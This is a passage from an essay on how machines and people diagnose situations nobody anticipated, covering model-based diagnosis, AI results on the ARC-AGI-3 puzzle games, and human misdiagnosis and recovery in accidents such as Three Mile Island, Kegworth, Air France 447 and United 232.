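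Somebody still has to supply the richer models. Davis listed seven kinds of fault in the order a program might consider them, starting with a single failed part and ending with errors of assembly and design. This list is far shorter than a list of states, since a single entry for bridges covers every pair of neighbouring pins, but it can be incomplete in the same way. Hamscher and Davis write that a set of suspects is complete only "with respect to the model, not with respect to the real device". Their example is a chip on which no two gates noticeably affect each other through the power supply, but all of them together may draw enough current to disturb its voltage.

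Model-based diagnosis would not have helped much in the four accidents described earlier, because it looks for broken components and none of those accidents came from one. De Kleer and Williams note that when a device doesn't match its model, a troubleshooter presumes the device is faulty, while a scientist presumes the model is wrong and changes it. Ariane's guidance units were specified on the troubleshooter's presumption, so they shut down when the real mistake was an assumption about the trajectory. A machine in a situation its designers did not foresee needs to revise its own model, as the scientist does.

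### Games without instructions

Large pretrained models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do some of this. Developers first train a neural network to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents, and usually train it on pictures too. They then train it further, often by rewarding it for solving problems whose answers a program can check. The finished model has no table of states and isn't restricted to a fixed set of labels.

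Suppose a car's camera shows three sets of traffic lights moving along a motorway at 90 km/h. A classifier trained on street scenes may label them "traffic light", and the stored action may be to brake. A pretrained model could combine what it has learned about motorways, lorries and roadworks, and conclude that the lights are cargo. But it could have seen that scene in training. Nobody can list everything in billions of training documents, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model worked it out or remembered it. A fair test needs situations invented for the purpose.

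The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a test of this kind. It consists of turn-based games on a coloured grid, with no instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, each of the 135 games was solved by at least one person with no prior knowledge.

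The score depends on efficiency as well as success. At the launch in March 2026, the formula for each level was

(human actions ÷ machine's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needs 10 actions and the machine needs 20, the machine gets 25% for that level. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. A low score can therefore reflect clumsy play as well as complete failure. Even so, the best models did very badly at first, as the official scores show:

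| Date (2026) | Model | Score with the standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| March, rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that shows the model each picture of the game and passes its moves back. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The different harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the older parts of a long conversation. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when ARC Prize switched off its extended reasoning, well above its best result in the standard harness.

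OpenAI had already tried something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old material, the model scored 38.3%. The increase from 7.8% probably overstates the effect, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims only a tripling, and the two figures may come from different sets of games.

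The effect of keeping a model's reasoning between moves makes sense if a state includes how the situation came about. Uber's program in Tempe discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. Similarly, a model that loses its reasoning after each move still receives the current board but may no longer have the reason for its last move.

Astra's 62.7% is the right score for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The 99.9% seems fair for judging what a machine can do in an unfamiliar game, because a company that deploys the model would use the same settings.

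A harness can also contain knowledge of the game. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness that people had built for that game, then 0% on an unfamiliar one. Together, the model and harness were a programmed decision machine, because the designers had worked out the game beforehand. The Provider Adapter supplies memory but no information about any game.

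### How Astra reads a game

Astra's notes contain something close to a state description of its own making. One note records the turn, the player's position, and that the player is carrying nothing and facing west. Nobody had given the model those variables, so it had to work out that they mattered, which an ordinary list cannot do. With the adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, from a pool of about 500 members of the public.

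ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra began with a program for finding its way, then added rules for combat and for the patrols' movements. It used another program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. This is discrepancy detection, as in the circuit with the multipliers, but when a prediction failed, Astra revised its model of the game instead of concluding that a part was faulty.

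*Schema* (2026) builds a system around this idea by having the model write a program that represents the game's rules. The full version scored 72.9% on the same efficiency measure. The paper concludes that leading models can understand unfamiliar environments. That seems right for environments like these, and the claim that machines can act only on situations somebody has listed no longer holds.

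### Familiar rules and safe experiments

The ARC-AGI-3 games may be less unfamiliar than they look. Claude Opus 5 was the first model to do well on them, and Anthropic developed it after the format had become public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Guanghan Ning's test of the model on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically level with two other models, and its lead over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way.

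Someone who states the rules before making a move has recognised the game, however impressive that looks. When the combination was unusual, this habit may have led Opus 5 to recognise the wrong game, a mistake like those in the accidents. Ning's tests are one person's private collection, a single puzzle is weak evidence, and the tests can't show what Anthropic trained the model on. But they suggest that working a situation out and looking it up are not entirely separate in a pretrained model. It can describe a new state by combining familiar rules, and it is probably less reliable when the rules themselves are unfamiliar.

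The same doubt applies to Astra, because it was released half a year after the games launched. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

A player can experiment, and this difference matters more for a machine in charge of a vehicle or a plant. Players normally begin by pressing a control to see what moves, and a bad guess loses them only a few points. The Cruise taxi in San Francisco could not safely experiment with a woman underneath it. A machine that can't experiment has to diagnose its situation from the readings it already has, as the circuit program did before anyone took another measurement. A high score for efficient exploration is weak evidence of how well a model does this.

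### Who can check the diagnosis

These results weaken the argument that a person must stay in the loop because the list of states is never complete. The list is still incomplete, but a machine that can derive a state does not need to find it in a table. The case for keeping a person in the loop now depends on how often the machine derives the wrong diagnosis, including in situations that a table would have handled correctly.

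At the subway company, 1.2% of incidents are of an unrecorded type. A machine with a table that handles every recorded type correctly and every new one wrongly makes 12 errors in 1,000 incidents. A machine that worked out each situation and got nine in ten of the new ones right would make only about one error on those 12, but it would make more errors overall than the table if it got more than about 1.1% of the familiar incidents wrong. The company could use the table for familiar incidents and have a machine work out the rest, but it would need a reliable way to tell which are which.

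The other issue is whether anyone can catch the errors. This is easy with the multipliers and adders, because the program can show which parts its prediction relied on, and an engineer can measure the output of multiplier 1 without trusting the program. A pretrained model can also give an explanation, but it may leave out much of what produced the answer. In the standard harness, ARC Prize could read everything that Astra carried forward from one move to the next. Astra performed best in the Provider Adapter, where it also carried forward reasoning that ARC Prize could not see.

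An instrument or a separate program can do some of the checking, as the measurement of multiplier 1 does. A person adds something only if he can form his own diagnosis before the machine acts, using evidence that the machine has not already interpreted.

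## How people misdiagnose, and the accidents that follow

Experienced people can often form their own diagnosis quickly and well. Pomerol and Adam retell a case from Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied firefighters, emergency nurses and others who decide under time pressure. A fire officer's crew attacked a fire inside a building, and he expected it to die down. When it didn't, he concluded that he had misjudged its location and got his crew out seconds before the ceiling collapsed.

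Klein found that such people rarely compare several options. They recognise the situation, think of one action, imagine carrying it out, and then watch whether the situation responds as it should. This is close to looking up a row in a table, except that the person keeps checking that the row fits, and in the accidents below that check failed.

### From first cue to fixed idea

People usually start a diagnosis from a few striking cues, such as a smell or an alarm, which bring a first hypothesis to mind. That hypothesis guides which instruments they look at and which questions they ask. They act on it and use it to interpret the result. A mistake at the start can therefore influence every later step, including the one that should reveal it.

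A result is useful evidence only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under another. For two hypotheses A and B, the rule is

odds of A to B afterwards = odds beforehand × P(result | A) / P(result | B)

Suppose the fire officer first thinks the fire is ten times as likely to be in the room his crew is spraying as somewhere else. The chance that it still burns fiercely after several minutes of water is perhaps 5% if it is in that room and perhaps 90% if it is elsewhere. If it is still burning fiercely by then, the odds that it is in the room fall from 10 to 10 × 0.05/0.9, or about 0.56, so the fire is now nearly twice as likely to be somewhere else.

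An officer can avoid this conclusion by deciding that the water pressure must be low. That explanation makes the result equally likely under both hypotheses, so the odds stay at ten to one. Each such explanation may be reasonable by itself, and a person can keep finding them for a long time.

David Woods, a psychologist who studied control rooms at the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, called this fixation. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), he listed it among the common weaknesses of people working with machines and said it makes them stop evaluating alternative hypotheses too early. He also listed trouble finding and combining the right data. The two problems can look the same to an observer, because someone who holds on to a wrong diagnosis may be ignoring contrary evidence or may never have found it.

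### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, reactor 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the water supply to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor's cooling water. Pressure in the cooling system rose, a relief valve opened to reduce it, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for about two hours and twenty minutes.

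The operators took a light on the control panel to mean that the valve was shut. BTW Media explains that the light showed only that the control system had sent the command to close, not whether the valve had closed.

The operators also had to deal with two valves that someone had left closed on the emergency water supply to the steam generators. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights that would have shown this, and the operators found and opened the valves after eight minutes. The alarms were little help in sorting out the rest. A shift supervisor later testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 of them lit, even in normal times.

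The main misreading concerned the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system, with water at the bottom and steam above it. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor itself, so the operators used the pressuriser level to judge how much water the whole system held. This works as long as the rest of the system is full. But as steam escaped through the stuck valve at the top of the pressuriser, water rose to take its place. The pressure also fell, so water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the bubbles pushed more water into the tank. The level therefore rose while the system was losing water.

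Training had prepared the operators badly for this. Devanney, drawing on the official inquiries, writes in *A Little Background* that their simulator always made pressure and pressuriser level move in the same direction. Instructors also drilled them never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without its steam cushion they would lose control of the pressure. If they did let it fill, the simulator stopped.

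Emergency pumps had started automatically about two minutes into the accident. Within another three minutes, the operators saw the rising level, concluded there was too much water, and cut the flow to under 380 litres a minute. The open valve was letting out about 830 litres a minute, so the system was losing at least 450 litres a minute overall. The level stayed high, which seemed to confirm their decision.

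Other evidence pointed to a leak. The pressure was falling, and the pipe downstream of the relief valve was much too hot for a closed valve. But the valve had been leaking slightly for weeks, which kept the pipe warm, so the operators attributed the heat to the old leak and to the valve's brief opening at the start. The fire officer's low water pressure was a similar case. A supervisor who had just come on duty finally suggested closing a second valve in the same line, which stopped the leak. By then the system had lost about 120,000 litres, and about half the reactor's core melted.

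The instruments didn't show this state, and the operators hadn't learned to recognise it. In the leaks they knew, pressure and level fell together. But the Reactor Safety Study had covered small leaks, and another crew had already been through much the same thing. In September 1977, during a start-up at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, a relief valve stuck open on a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also saw the level rise and cut the emergency flow. They worked out what was wrong and closed off the leak after about 20 minutes. The reactor was at only 9% of full power, and the core was unharmed.

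In early 1978, Bert Dunn, an engineer at the manufacturer, warned colleagues in writing that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core, and he proposed new instructions for operators. The company had not sent them out when the accident at Three Mile Island happened 13 months later. The people in the control room had never seen Dunn's memorandum, which contained the right diagnosis.

### Kegworth, 1989

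At Kegworth, the crew had accurate instruments and a familiar type of fault, but identified the wrong engine. On 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 flying from London to Belfast was climbing through 28,300 feet when a fan blade broke in the left engine. The aircraft shuddered, and smoke and a smell of burning reached the cockpit. *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990), the official investigation, gives a second-by-second account of what happened next.

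The commander looked at the engine instruments but got no clear indication. He thought the smoke was coming forward from the passenger cabin, and he suspected the right engine because of what he knew about the air conditioning. When he asked the first officer which engine it was, the first officer started to say the left, then said the right. The commander told him to throttle back the right engine 19 seconds after the shuddering began, though its readings were steady at the time. The aircraft had also been rolling slowly to the left, which would fit weaker thrust on that side.

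The shuddering stopped within two seconds of the crew throttling back the healthy right-hand engine. They had first switched off the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power automatically, and this probably allowed the damaged engine to settle at a slightly lower speed and run smoothly. The smoke also began to clear, and the smell went after they shut the right-hand engine down completely, about two minutes into the emergency. The commander later said this finally convinced him that they had shut down the faulty engine.

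Some invented figures show how strong this evidence must have seemed. Suppose the crew first thought either engine equally likely to be damaged. If it was the right one, throttling it back would stop the shuddering 95% of the time. If it was the left one, they might expect the shuddering to stop by coincidence 5% of the time. Once the shuddering stopped, the odds would then be 19 to 1 that the right engine was damaged. But if switching off the autothrottle stops the shuddering from a damaged left engine half the time, which the crew could hardly have known, the correct odds are only 1.9 to 1.

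The vibration gauge for the left engine stayed at its maximum for several minutes. If a healthy engine gives such a reading one time in 50, and a damaged one nine times in ten, the reading is 45 times as likely if the left engine is damaged. That is enough to overturn odds of 19 to 1 that the right engine is the damaged one. But vibration gauges on older aircraft had a reputation for false readings. If a pilot thinks a healthy engine could show the maximum half the time, the same reading reduces the odds only to about 11 to 1, and the right engine still seems to be the damaged one. The gauge was also small, on a new electronic display, and the two pilots had just 76 hours between them on this version of the 737.

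The commander did look for more evidence. He asked the senior flight attendant, who said yes, there had been smoke in the cabin. This agreed with his theory, but damage to either engine could have filled the cabin with smoke. Asking whether anyone had seen flames would have been more useful, because many passengers and three cabin attendants had seen them coming from the left engine. When the commander announced that the trouble was in the right engine, nobody corrected him. The attendants who had seen the flames said later that they hadn't heard him mention the right engine.

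During the descent, the commander began to review the symptoms, but a radio message interrupted him. The damaged engine ran well enough at low power, but it failed 2.4 nautical miles (4.4 km) from the runway, after the crew increased its power on the final approach. The aircraft hit a motorway embankment, and 47 of the 126 people aboard died.

Engine failure is on every airline pilot's list, so the crew failed to recognise a listed state. But Trimble reports that the combination of heavy vibration, noise and a smell of fire was outside their training and experience, and that they reacted too soon, before taking in the instruments. The first outside diagnosis was also wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pilot Shut Down Wrong Engine in British Crash, Probers Find*, officials initially said both engines appeared to have failed, although the odds against that were several million to one.

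### Air France 447, 2009

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris fell into the Atlantic, and all 228 people aboard died. It went from level flight at 35,000 feet to the sea in about four and a half minutes, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were at the controls.

The first event was minor. Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed, and the speed readings no longer agreed. The autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a simpler mode that does not prevent a stall. The procedure for unreliable airspeed was essentially to hold a known combination of pitch and engine power until the readings came back. The *Final Report* (2012) by BEA, the French accident investigation agency, found that the crew never connected the loss of speed readings with that procedure.

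The pilot flying raised the nose instead. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose, but he mostly kept pulling back, with the engines near full power, while the aircraft fell at about 10,000 feet a minute.

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that neither pilot referred to it. The airframe was also shaking, which at high altitude can happen when a plane flies too fast as well as too slowly, and one of the pilots wondered aloud whether they were going very fast.

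Then the stall warning stopped, although the stall had deepened. The measured airspeed had dropped so low that the computers rejected the readings the warning relied on. When the pilot lowered the nose a little, the airspeed rose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but from inside the cockpit it seemed to cause a stall, while raising the nose seemed to cure it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. He had not seen how the situation developed, and he did not identify the stall in time either.

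Unreliable airspeed and the stall were both listed states with stored actions, but the crew recognised neither in time to use those actions. The instruments were partly to blame for the stall, because no cockpit display directly showed the angle of the wings to the air, and the warning stopped when the crew needed it most. The pilots also had little practice in flying by hand at that height, where the autopilot normally flies the plane.

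### Crews in simulators

Accident reports describe only the crews who failed, so they can't show how often people misdiagnose or recover. Simulator studies can show a little more, because researchers know the system's true state and can put several crews through the same scenario.

In 1984 Woods reported on 99 simulated emergencies, of eight kinds, run with 23 experienced nuclear crews. He separated errors in carrying out an intention, such as turning the wrong switch, from errors in identifying the state of the plant. The crews caught about half of their execution errors themselves, but none of their errors about the plant's state. When those were corrected, it was by someone new to the problem, like the supervisor who arrived at Three Mile Island.

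The difference arises because an operator who turns the wrong switch sees a result he didn't expect, while one who has misread the plant and turns the switch he meant to turn sees what he expected, at least at first. The zero covers only what the crews noticed before each run ended, and it comes from a small number of crews in control rooms of the early 1980s. It still weakens the argument for putting a person in the loop to catch errors, if the person dealing with the problem is also the only one checking the diagnosis.

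Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) studied crews using the newer emergency procedures that plants introduced after Three Mile Island. They designed variants of two emergencies that the procedures did not fully cover. In one, cooling water leaked from the reactor into a connected system outside the containment building; in the other, the reactor lost its means of getting rid of heat. Up to 11 crews at each of two plants took part, giving 38 runs. The crews still had to diagnose what was happening to handle the parts that the procedures missed, and in a number of runs they did so successfully. The study didn't compare them with crews who stuck to the text, so it doesn't show how much their diagnoses helped overall.

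One difficulty for pilots is that they know in training which problem is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots three abnormal events that they had to practise regularly: a stall, a sudden wind shift near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot met the events both in the familiar form used in training and unexpectedly. The pilots' responses were correct and much alike when the events took the familiar form, but less appropriate and widely varied when the events were unexpected.

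The pilots knew the right actions, as they had just shown. They had too little practice in recognising when to use them, because in training they had always known from the instructor or the timetable what was coming. Landman and colleagues found much the same in 2017 with 20 airline pilots who recovered from a stall in a simulator, once expecting it and once not. The pilots had more trouble following the recovery steps they had learned when the stall was unexpected.

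A second experiment by Landman and colleagues (2018) tested a remedy by having one group of pilots practise handling faults in a varied and unpredictable order and another in a predictable one. The first group then did better when a new problem surprised them. Some of what looks like a limit of human diagnosis is therefore a limit of people's training, though the experiment used only 20 pilots and tested them soon after the training.

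### Whether misdiagnosis is the main source of accidents

Published counts can support or contradict the claim that misdiagnosis causes most accidents, depending on how the researchers code their cases. Mica Endsley reported in 1995 that 88% of the major airline accidents involving human error were due to problems with what she calls situation awareness. Shappell and colleagues (2007) sorted 1,020 American commercial aviation accidents with a different scheme and found that skill errors, such as poor handling of the controls, were more common than decision errors.

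Even within Endsley's scheme, the share of errors that counts as misdiagnosis depends heavily on how diagnosis is defined. In 1996, she and Debra Jones reviewed incident reports from pilots and controllers. In 76% of the errors, the person had failed to take in information. In 20%, the person had the information but misunderstood it, and in the rest, the person misjudged what would happen next. Misdiagnosis accounts for 96% of the errors if diagnosis means identifying the current state, which covers the first two groups, but 20% if it means interpreting evidence one has already noticed.

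Counting only accidents can also hide how well crews diagnose faults. Suppose crews meet 1,000 faults and diagnose 98% of them correctly. Half of the 20 they get wrong end in an accident, and so do 1% of the 980 they get right, which makes about ten accidents of each kind. An investigator who reads only the accident reports would find misdiagnosis in about half of them, even though the crews misdiagnosed only 2% of the faults.

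Something similar happened with the A330's probes. French investigators examined 13 earlier flights on which similar aircraft had lost reliable speed readings. They found no sign that any of the crews had carried out the steps of the procedure that pilots are meant to know by heart, and four crews had not identified the problem as unreliable airspeed. All 13 aircraft landed safely. Failing to find the right procedure was evidently common, but it was treated as a cause only on the flight where a pilot also pulled the nose up and held it there.

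Two other 737-400s broke the same kind of fan blade in June 1989, and their crews landed safely. Those landings suggest that the Kegworth crash was not inevitable. They are weaker evidence that the Kegworth crew were unusually careless, because by then 737 pilots in Britain knew what had happened at Kegworth.

Knowing the outcome also makes a diagnosis look easier than it was. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave students an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34%. Those told that the British had won put it at 57%, judging from the same account.

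Knowing the outcome also affects professional reviewers' judgments. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases where a patient was harmed. They prepared two versions of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. An investigator who already knows which engine was damaged will find it similarly hard to see the instruments as the pilots did. Hindsight can change judgments such as "they should have noticed", though it does not change the recorded readings and timings.

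The hardest question in tracing an accident's causes is where to stop. The operators at Three Mile Island misread the plant, but their indicator light showed the command sent to a valve rather than its position, their simulator training had taught them a false rule, and they had no gauge for the water in the reactor. An investigator could correctly classify the accident under either "operator error" or "display design". It is more useful to compare repairs. A light wired to the valve's actual position would probably have prevented that misdiagnosis in most crews, while replacing the operators with others from the same training course might have changed nothing.

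French courts have reached opposite verdicts on flight 447. In 2023 a lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter. It found that they had made mistakes, but that nobody could prove these had caused the crash. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies on 21 May 2026 and called them "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge said that the lower court had overlooked the causal chain within which the pilots acted. The charges were that the companies had not done enough to warn crews about known trouble with the probes or to train them for it. Both companies said they would appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026).

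"Solely" seems too strong as an explanation of the crash, given the 13 crews who lost their speed readings and landed. But a court decides who must answer for an accident, and it can reasonably hold a company responsible for its pilots' mistake. The court did not dispute that the pilots failed to identify the stall, but treated their failure as something the companies could have made less likely by replacing the probes sooner and by letting pilots practise for a probe failure before they faced one over the ocean at night.

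## What people add when the situation is new

The case for keeping a person in the loop depends on people being able to do something useful in a state that no designer listed. The most important abilities are noticing that a situation doesn't fit, getting information from outside the machine's inputs, thinking through an action before trying it, and changing the goal when the original one is out of reach. The crews who misdiagnosed their emergencies had these abilities too, so the case also depends on how often the abilities work and how often people use them to interfere with a machine that was right.

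### How fire officers decide

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 American fire officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently. At more than 80% of these points, the officer had recognised the situation as typical and taken the typical action. Fewer than 12% showed any sign that he had compared options side by side. Most officers didn't feel that they had made decisions at all.

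The recognition-primed decision model came from these interviews. In this model, the officer matches the scene to a prototype, a general pattern formed from many similar fires. The prototype gives him a usual action, one or two fallback options, and expectations about what should happen next. If he has time, he imagines carrying out the action. He then uses it, adjusts it, or drops it and considers the next one. Because he considers the options one at a time, he always has something ready to do.

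Pomerol and Adam retell the story of a house fire in which an officer saved his crew after the fire didn't respond as he expected. In their version, he works out that he has misjudged where the fire is. In the slightly different original account, he sprayed what seemed to be the seat of the fire, at the back of the house, and the water had less effect than he expected. He backed off and tried again while the house was getting very hot and strangely quiet. He said later that he had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed above the real fire, which was in the basement.

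The officer credited a sixth sense, but Klein and his co-authors suggest that he detected a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which normally go together. He left without a diagnosis. Detecting the mismatch was enough because leaving was a safe default. The example is famous, but even among incidents chosen for their difficulty, only three of the 156 decisions began with a mismatch of this kind.

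Another incident shows both the value and the limits of imagining an action first. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down on the supports of a sign at a highway overpass. The officer thought of two standard rescue harnesses, but both fastened from the front, and when he pictured turning her over he saw that she and his crew could fall. He considered using one of the harnesses in a different way, but that seemed too complicated, so he chose a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. He decided in less than a minute. But the belt was made for a sturdy firefighter in a thick coat, and the woman slipped through it, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The officer had not considered her size when he imagined the rescue, and a written table can leave out a variable in the same way. Afterwards he realised that a simple rope would have worked.

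Officers also changed their goals. One was fighting a fire in the laundry chute of an apartment building when he saw smoke coming from under the roof at the front. He pictured the flames spreading up the chute and along the top floor, called for more crews, and switched from putting out the fire to getting people out.

These accounts rest on the officers' memories, and Klein and colleagues studied how the officers decided, not whether they were right. Recognition also depends on having seen something similar. One fire, at an oil pumping station, took almost a week to contain and was unlike anything the local firefighters had experienced. At that fire, they compared options or invented new ones at 12 of 22 decision points, against 17 of 134 in the other incidents, and they eventually had to bring in consultants. When a situation is new enough, experts can't rely on fast recognition and have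 to reason slowly, if there is time.

### Flying with two throttles

On 19 July 1989, United Airlines flight 232, a three-engined DC-10 with 296 people aboard, was cruising at 37,000 feet over Iowa when a disk in its tail engine broke apart. The fragments cut the lines of two of the three hydraulic systems that moved all the aircraft's control surfaces, and the engine's break-up wrecked the third.

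The NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990) describes a failure that the crew could easily diagnose but had no procedure for. The hydraulic gauges read zero, which showed that all three systems were lost. The manufacturer, the regulator and the airline had all considered this too unlikely to need a procedure, and crews practised losing only two.

The aircraft began a descending turn to the right. The captain reduced power on the left engine, and the wings came level. From then on, the crew steered by setting the two remaining engines to different power levels. Controlling height was harder. An aircraft with a fixed tail tends towards one speed. If it is too slow, it descends and speeds up, overshoots that speed, then climbs and slows down again, in a cycle that takes about a minute. The pilots could damp this cycle with small changes in power, but a change might take 20 to 40 seconds to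 have its full effect, so they had to anticipate what the aircraft would be doing half a minute later.

The crew also went looking for information. A DC-10 instructor travelling off duty in first class offered to help, and the captain sent him back to look at the wings. The instructor reported that the control surfaces weren't moving. He then took over the throttles, one in each hand, which left the captain and first officer free to work the flight controls. Later, the flight engineer went to the cabin and saw damage to the tail. The damage and the vibration persuaded the crew that the aircraft might be breaking up and that they should land as soon as possible.

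They reached the airport at Sioux City 44 minutes after the explosion. In the last seconds the aircraft was flying at 215 knots and descending at 1,620 feet a minute. The right wing dropped when the aircraft was about 100 feet above the ground. That wing struck first, and the aircraft broke up and caught fire. The crash killed 111 people, and another passenger died a month later, but 184 survived.

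The NTSB then had line captains, instructors and test pilots fly the same emergency in a simulator. The pilots could control the speed, the direction or the point of touchdown separately, but it was virtually impossible to control all three at once. The investigators concluded that training would not have helped and that nobody could have landed the damaged aircraft successfully on a runway. They wrote that the crew's performance "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations". Reaching the airport was therefore an achievement, but how many people survived the impact probably depended a good deal on luck. In 1985, the crew of a Boeing 747 over Japan lost all four hydraulic systems and also tried to steer with engine power. That aircraft hit a mountain, and more than 500 people died.

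After the accident, regulators ordered airlines to fit DC-10s with a valve that closes automatically when fluid drains from the third hydraulic system, so that some control remains after similar damage. NASA engineers also wrote software to steer an aircraft with its engines alone, and in 1995 a test pilot used it to land an MD-11, the successor to the DC-10. People had to deal with this state first, but once designers knew to plan for it, a program could handle the throttles better than people could.

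### Fifty minutes of messages

Qantas flight 32 was a different kind of success and ended better. On 4 November 2010, the Airbus A380 was climbing out of Singapore with 469 people aboard when a turbine disc burst in one of its four engines. Debris damaged the left wing and many of the aircraft's systems.

The A380's monitoring system detects faults and displays the steps stored for each one. It is close to a programmed decision machine, except that the pilots carry out most of the steps. Engineers had written procedures for the individual faults, but not for the combination this crew faced. According to the Australian investigators' report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (ATSB, 2013), the crew first had to decide whether to land at once. The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so they circled near the airport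 and worked through the messages, which took about 50 minutes.

The second officer went into the cabin to look at the damage. A Qantas pilot travelling as a passenger pointed out a fuel leak visible on the entertainment screens, which were showing the view from a camera on the tail. The second officer saw the leak from the lower deck. When further messages about the fuel system appeared, the crew decided not to transfer any more fuel because they weren't sure the system was intact. Transferring fuel, the stored action, was a reasonable response to the fault on the display, but it could have been wrong for an aircraft with a damaged wing.

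The captain, Richard de Crespigny, has since described asking what still worked instead of what had failed. The crew completed the procedures first, apart from such exceptions, although some retellings make it sound as if they abandoned the checklists. They then checked which systems they could use for landing. They had reduced braking, fewer working spoilers and no slats on the front of the wings. After some difficulty, they calculated that the runway was long enough. They also tested how the aircraft handled in each landing configuration before relying on it, and they landed safely.

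Asking which functions remain, instead of which systems have failed, makes the problem much smaller. The possible combinations of failed systems are far too many to list, but a landing needs only a few functions, such as steering, slowing down and stopping. A crew that knows it has these can land without identifying the combination.

Both crews had time and extra pilots, which many crews lack. Their aircraft stayed in the air long enough for them to think, and on the Qantas flight the autopilot flew the aircraft while they worked. United's crew of three had a fourth pilot to work the throttles, and Qantas happened to have five pilots in the cockpit because two captains were there for a training check. Boy (2020), in *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years*, writes that ocean-crossing airliners carried five technical crew until the 1950s and now carry two, with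 proposals for one. A crew that small may have nobody free to walk through the cabin.

### Rescues that nobody counts

Two famous flights can't show how often people save a situation. Accident figures can't either, because investigators count the flights that crash, and hardly anyone counts those that could have crashed but didn't. In a NASA study, *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) compare this with a problem from the Second World War. Allied officers wanted to put armour where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that they should protect the places without holes, since aircraft hit there had not come back. Accident data have the opposite gap, because they leave out the successful flights.

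An American working group on cockpit automation, cited in the study, reported that crews have to deal with a malfunction on 20% of flights. The study also puts the chance of a fatal accident on a commercial jet flight at about one in 5 million. Together, these figures imply roughly a million malfunctions for every fatal accident, and some fatal accidents don't begin with a malfunction.

Human error plays a part in up to 80% of accidents, and some companies have concluded that fully automated flight, without pilots, would be safest. In 10 million flights, there would be about two fatal accidents and 2 million malfunctions. Removing every human error would prevent at most 1.6 of those accidents. If the automated system mishandled one malfunction in a million badly enough to cause a crash, it would cause two new accidents.

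But most of the million malfunctions are presumably minor faults with a checklist, which the crew deals with by carrying out a stored action. An automatic system could probably handle many of them too, so the 20% figure is weak evidence about unanticipated states.

Holbrook and colleagues looked for ways to get a count by interviewing pilots and air traffic controllers and searching flight recordings, but they did not produce one of their own. For instance, they found flights on which the pilot had reset the speed or slowed the descent early enough to avoid being too fast at 1,000 feet. Such actions rarely reach a database, because pilots regard them as part of the job and have no reason to report them.

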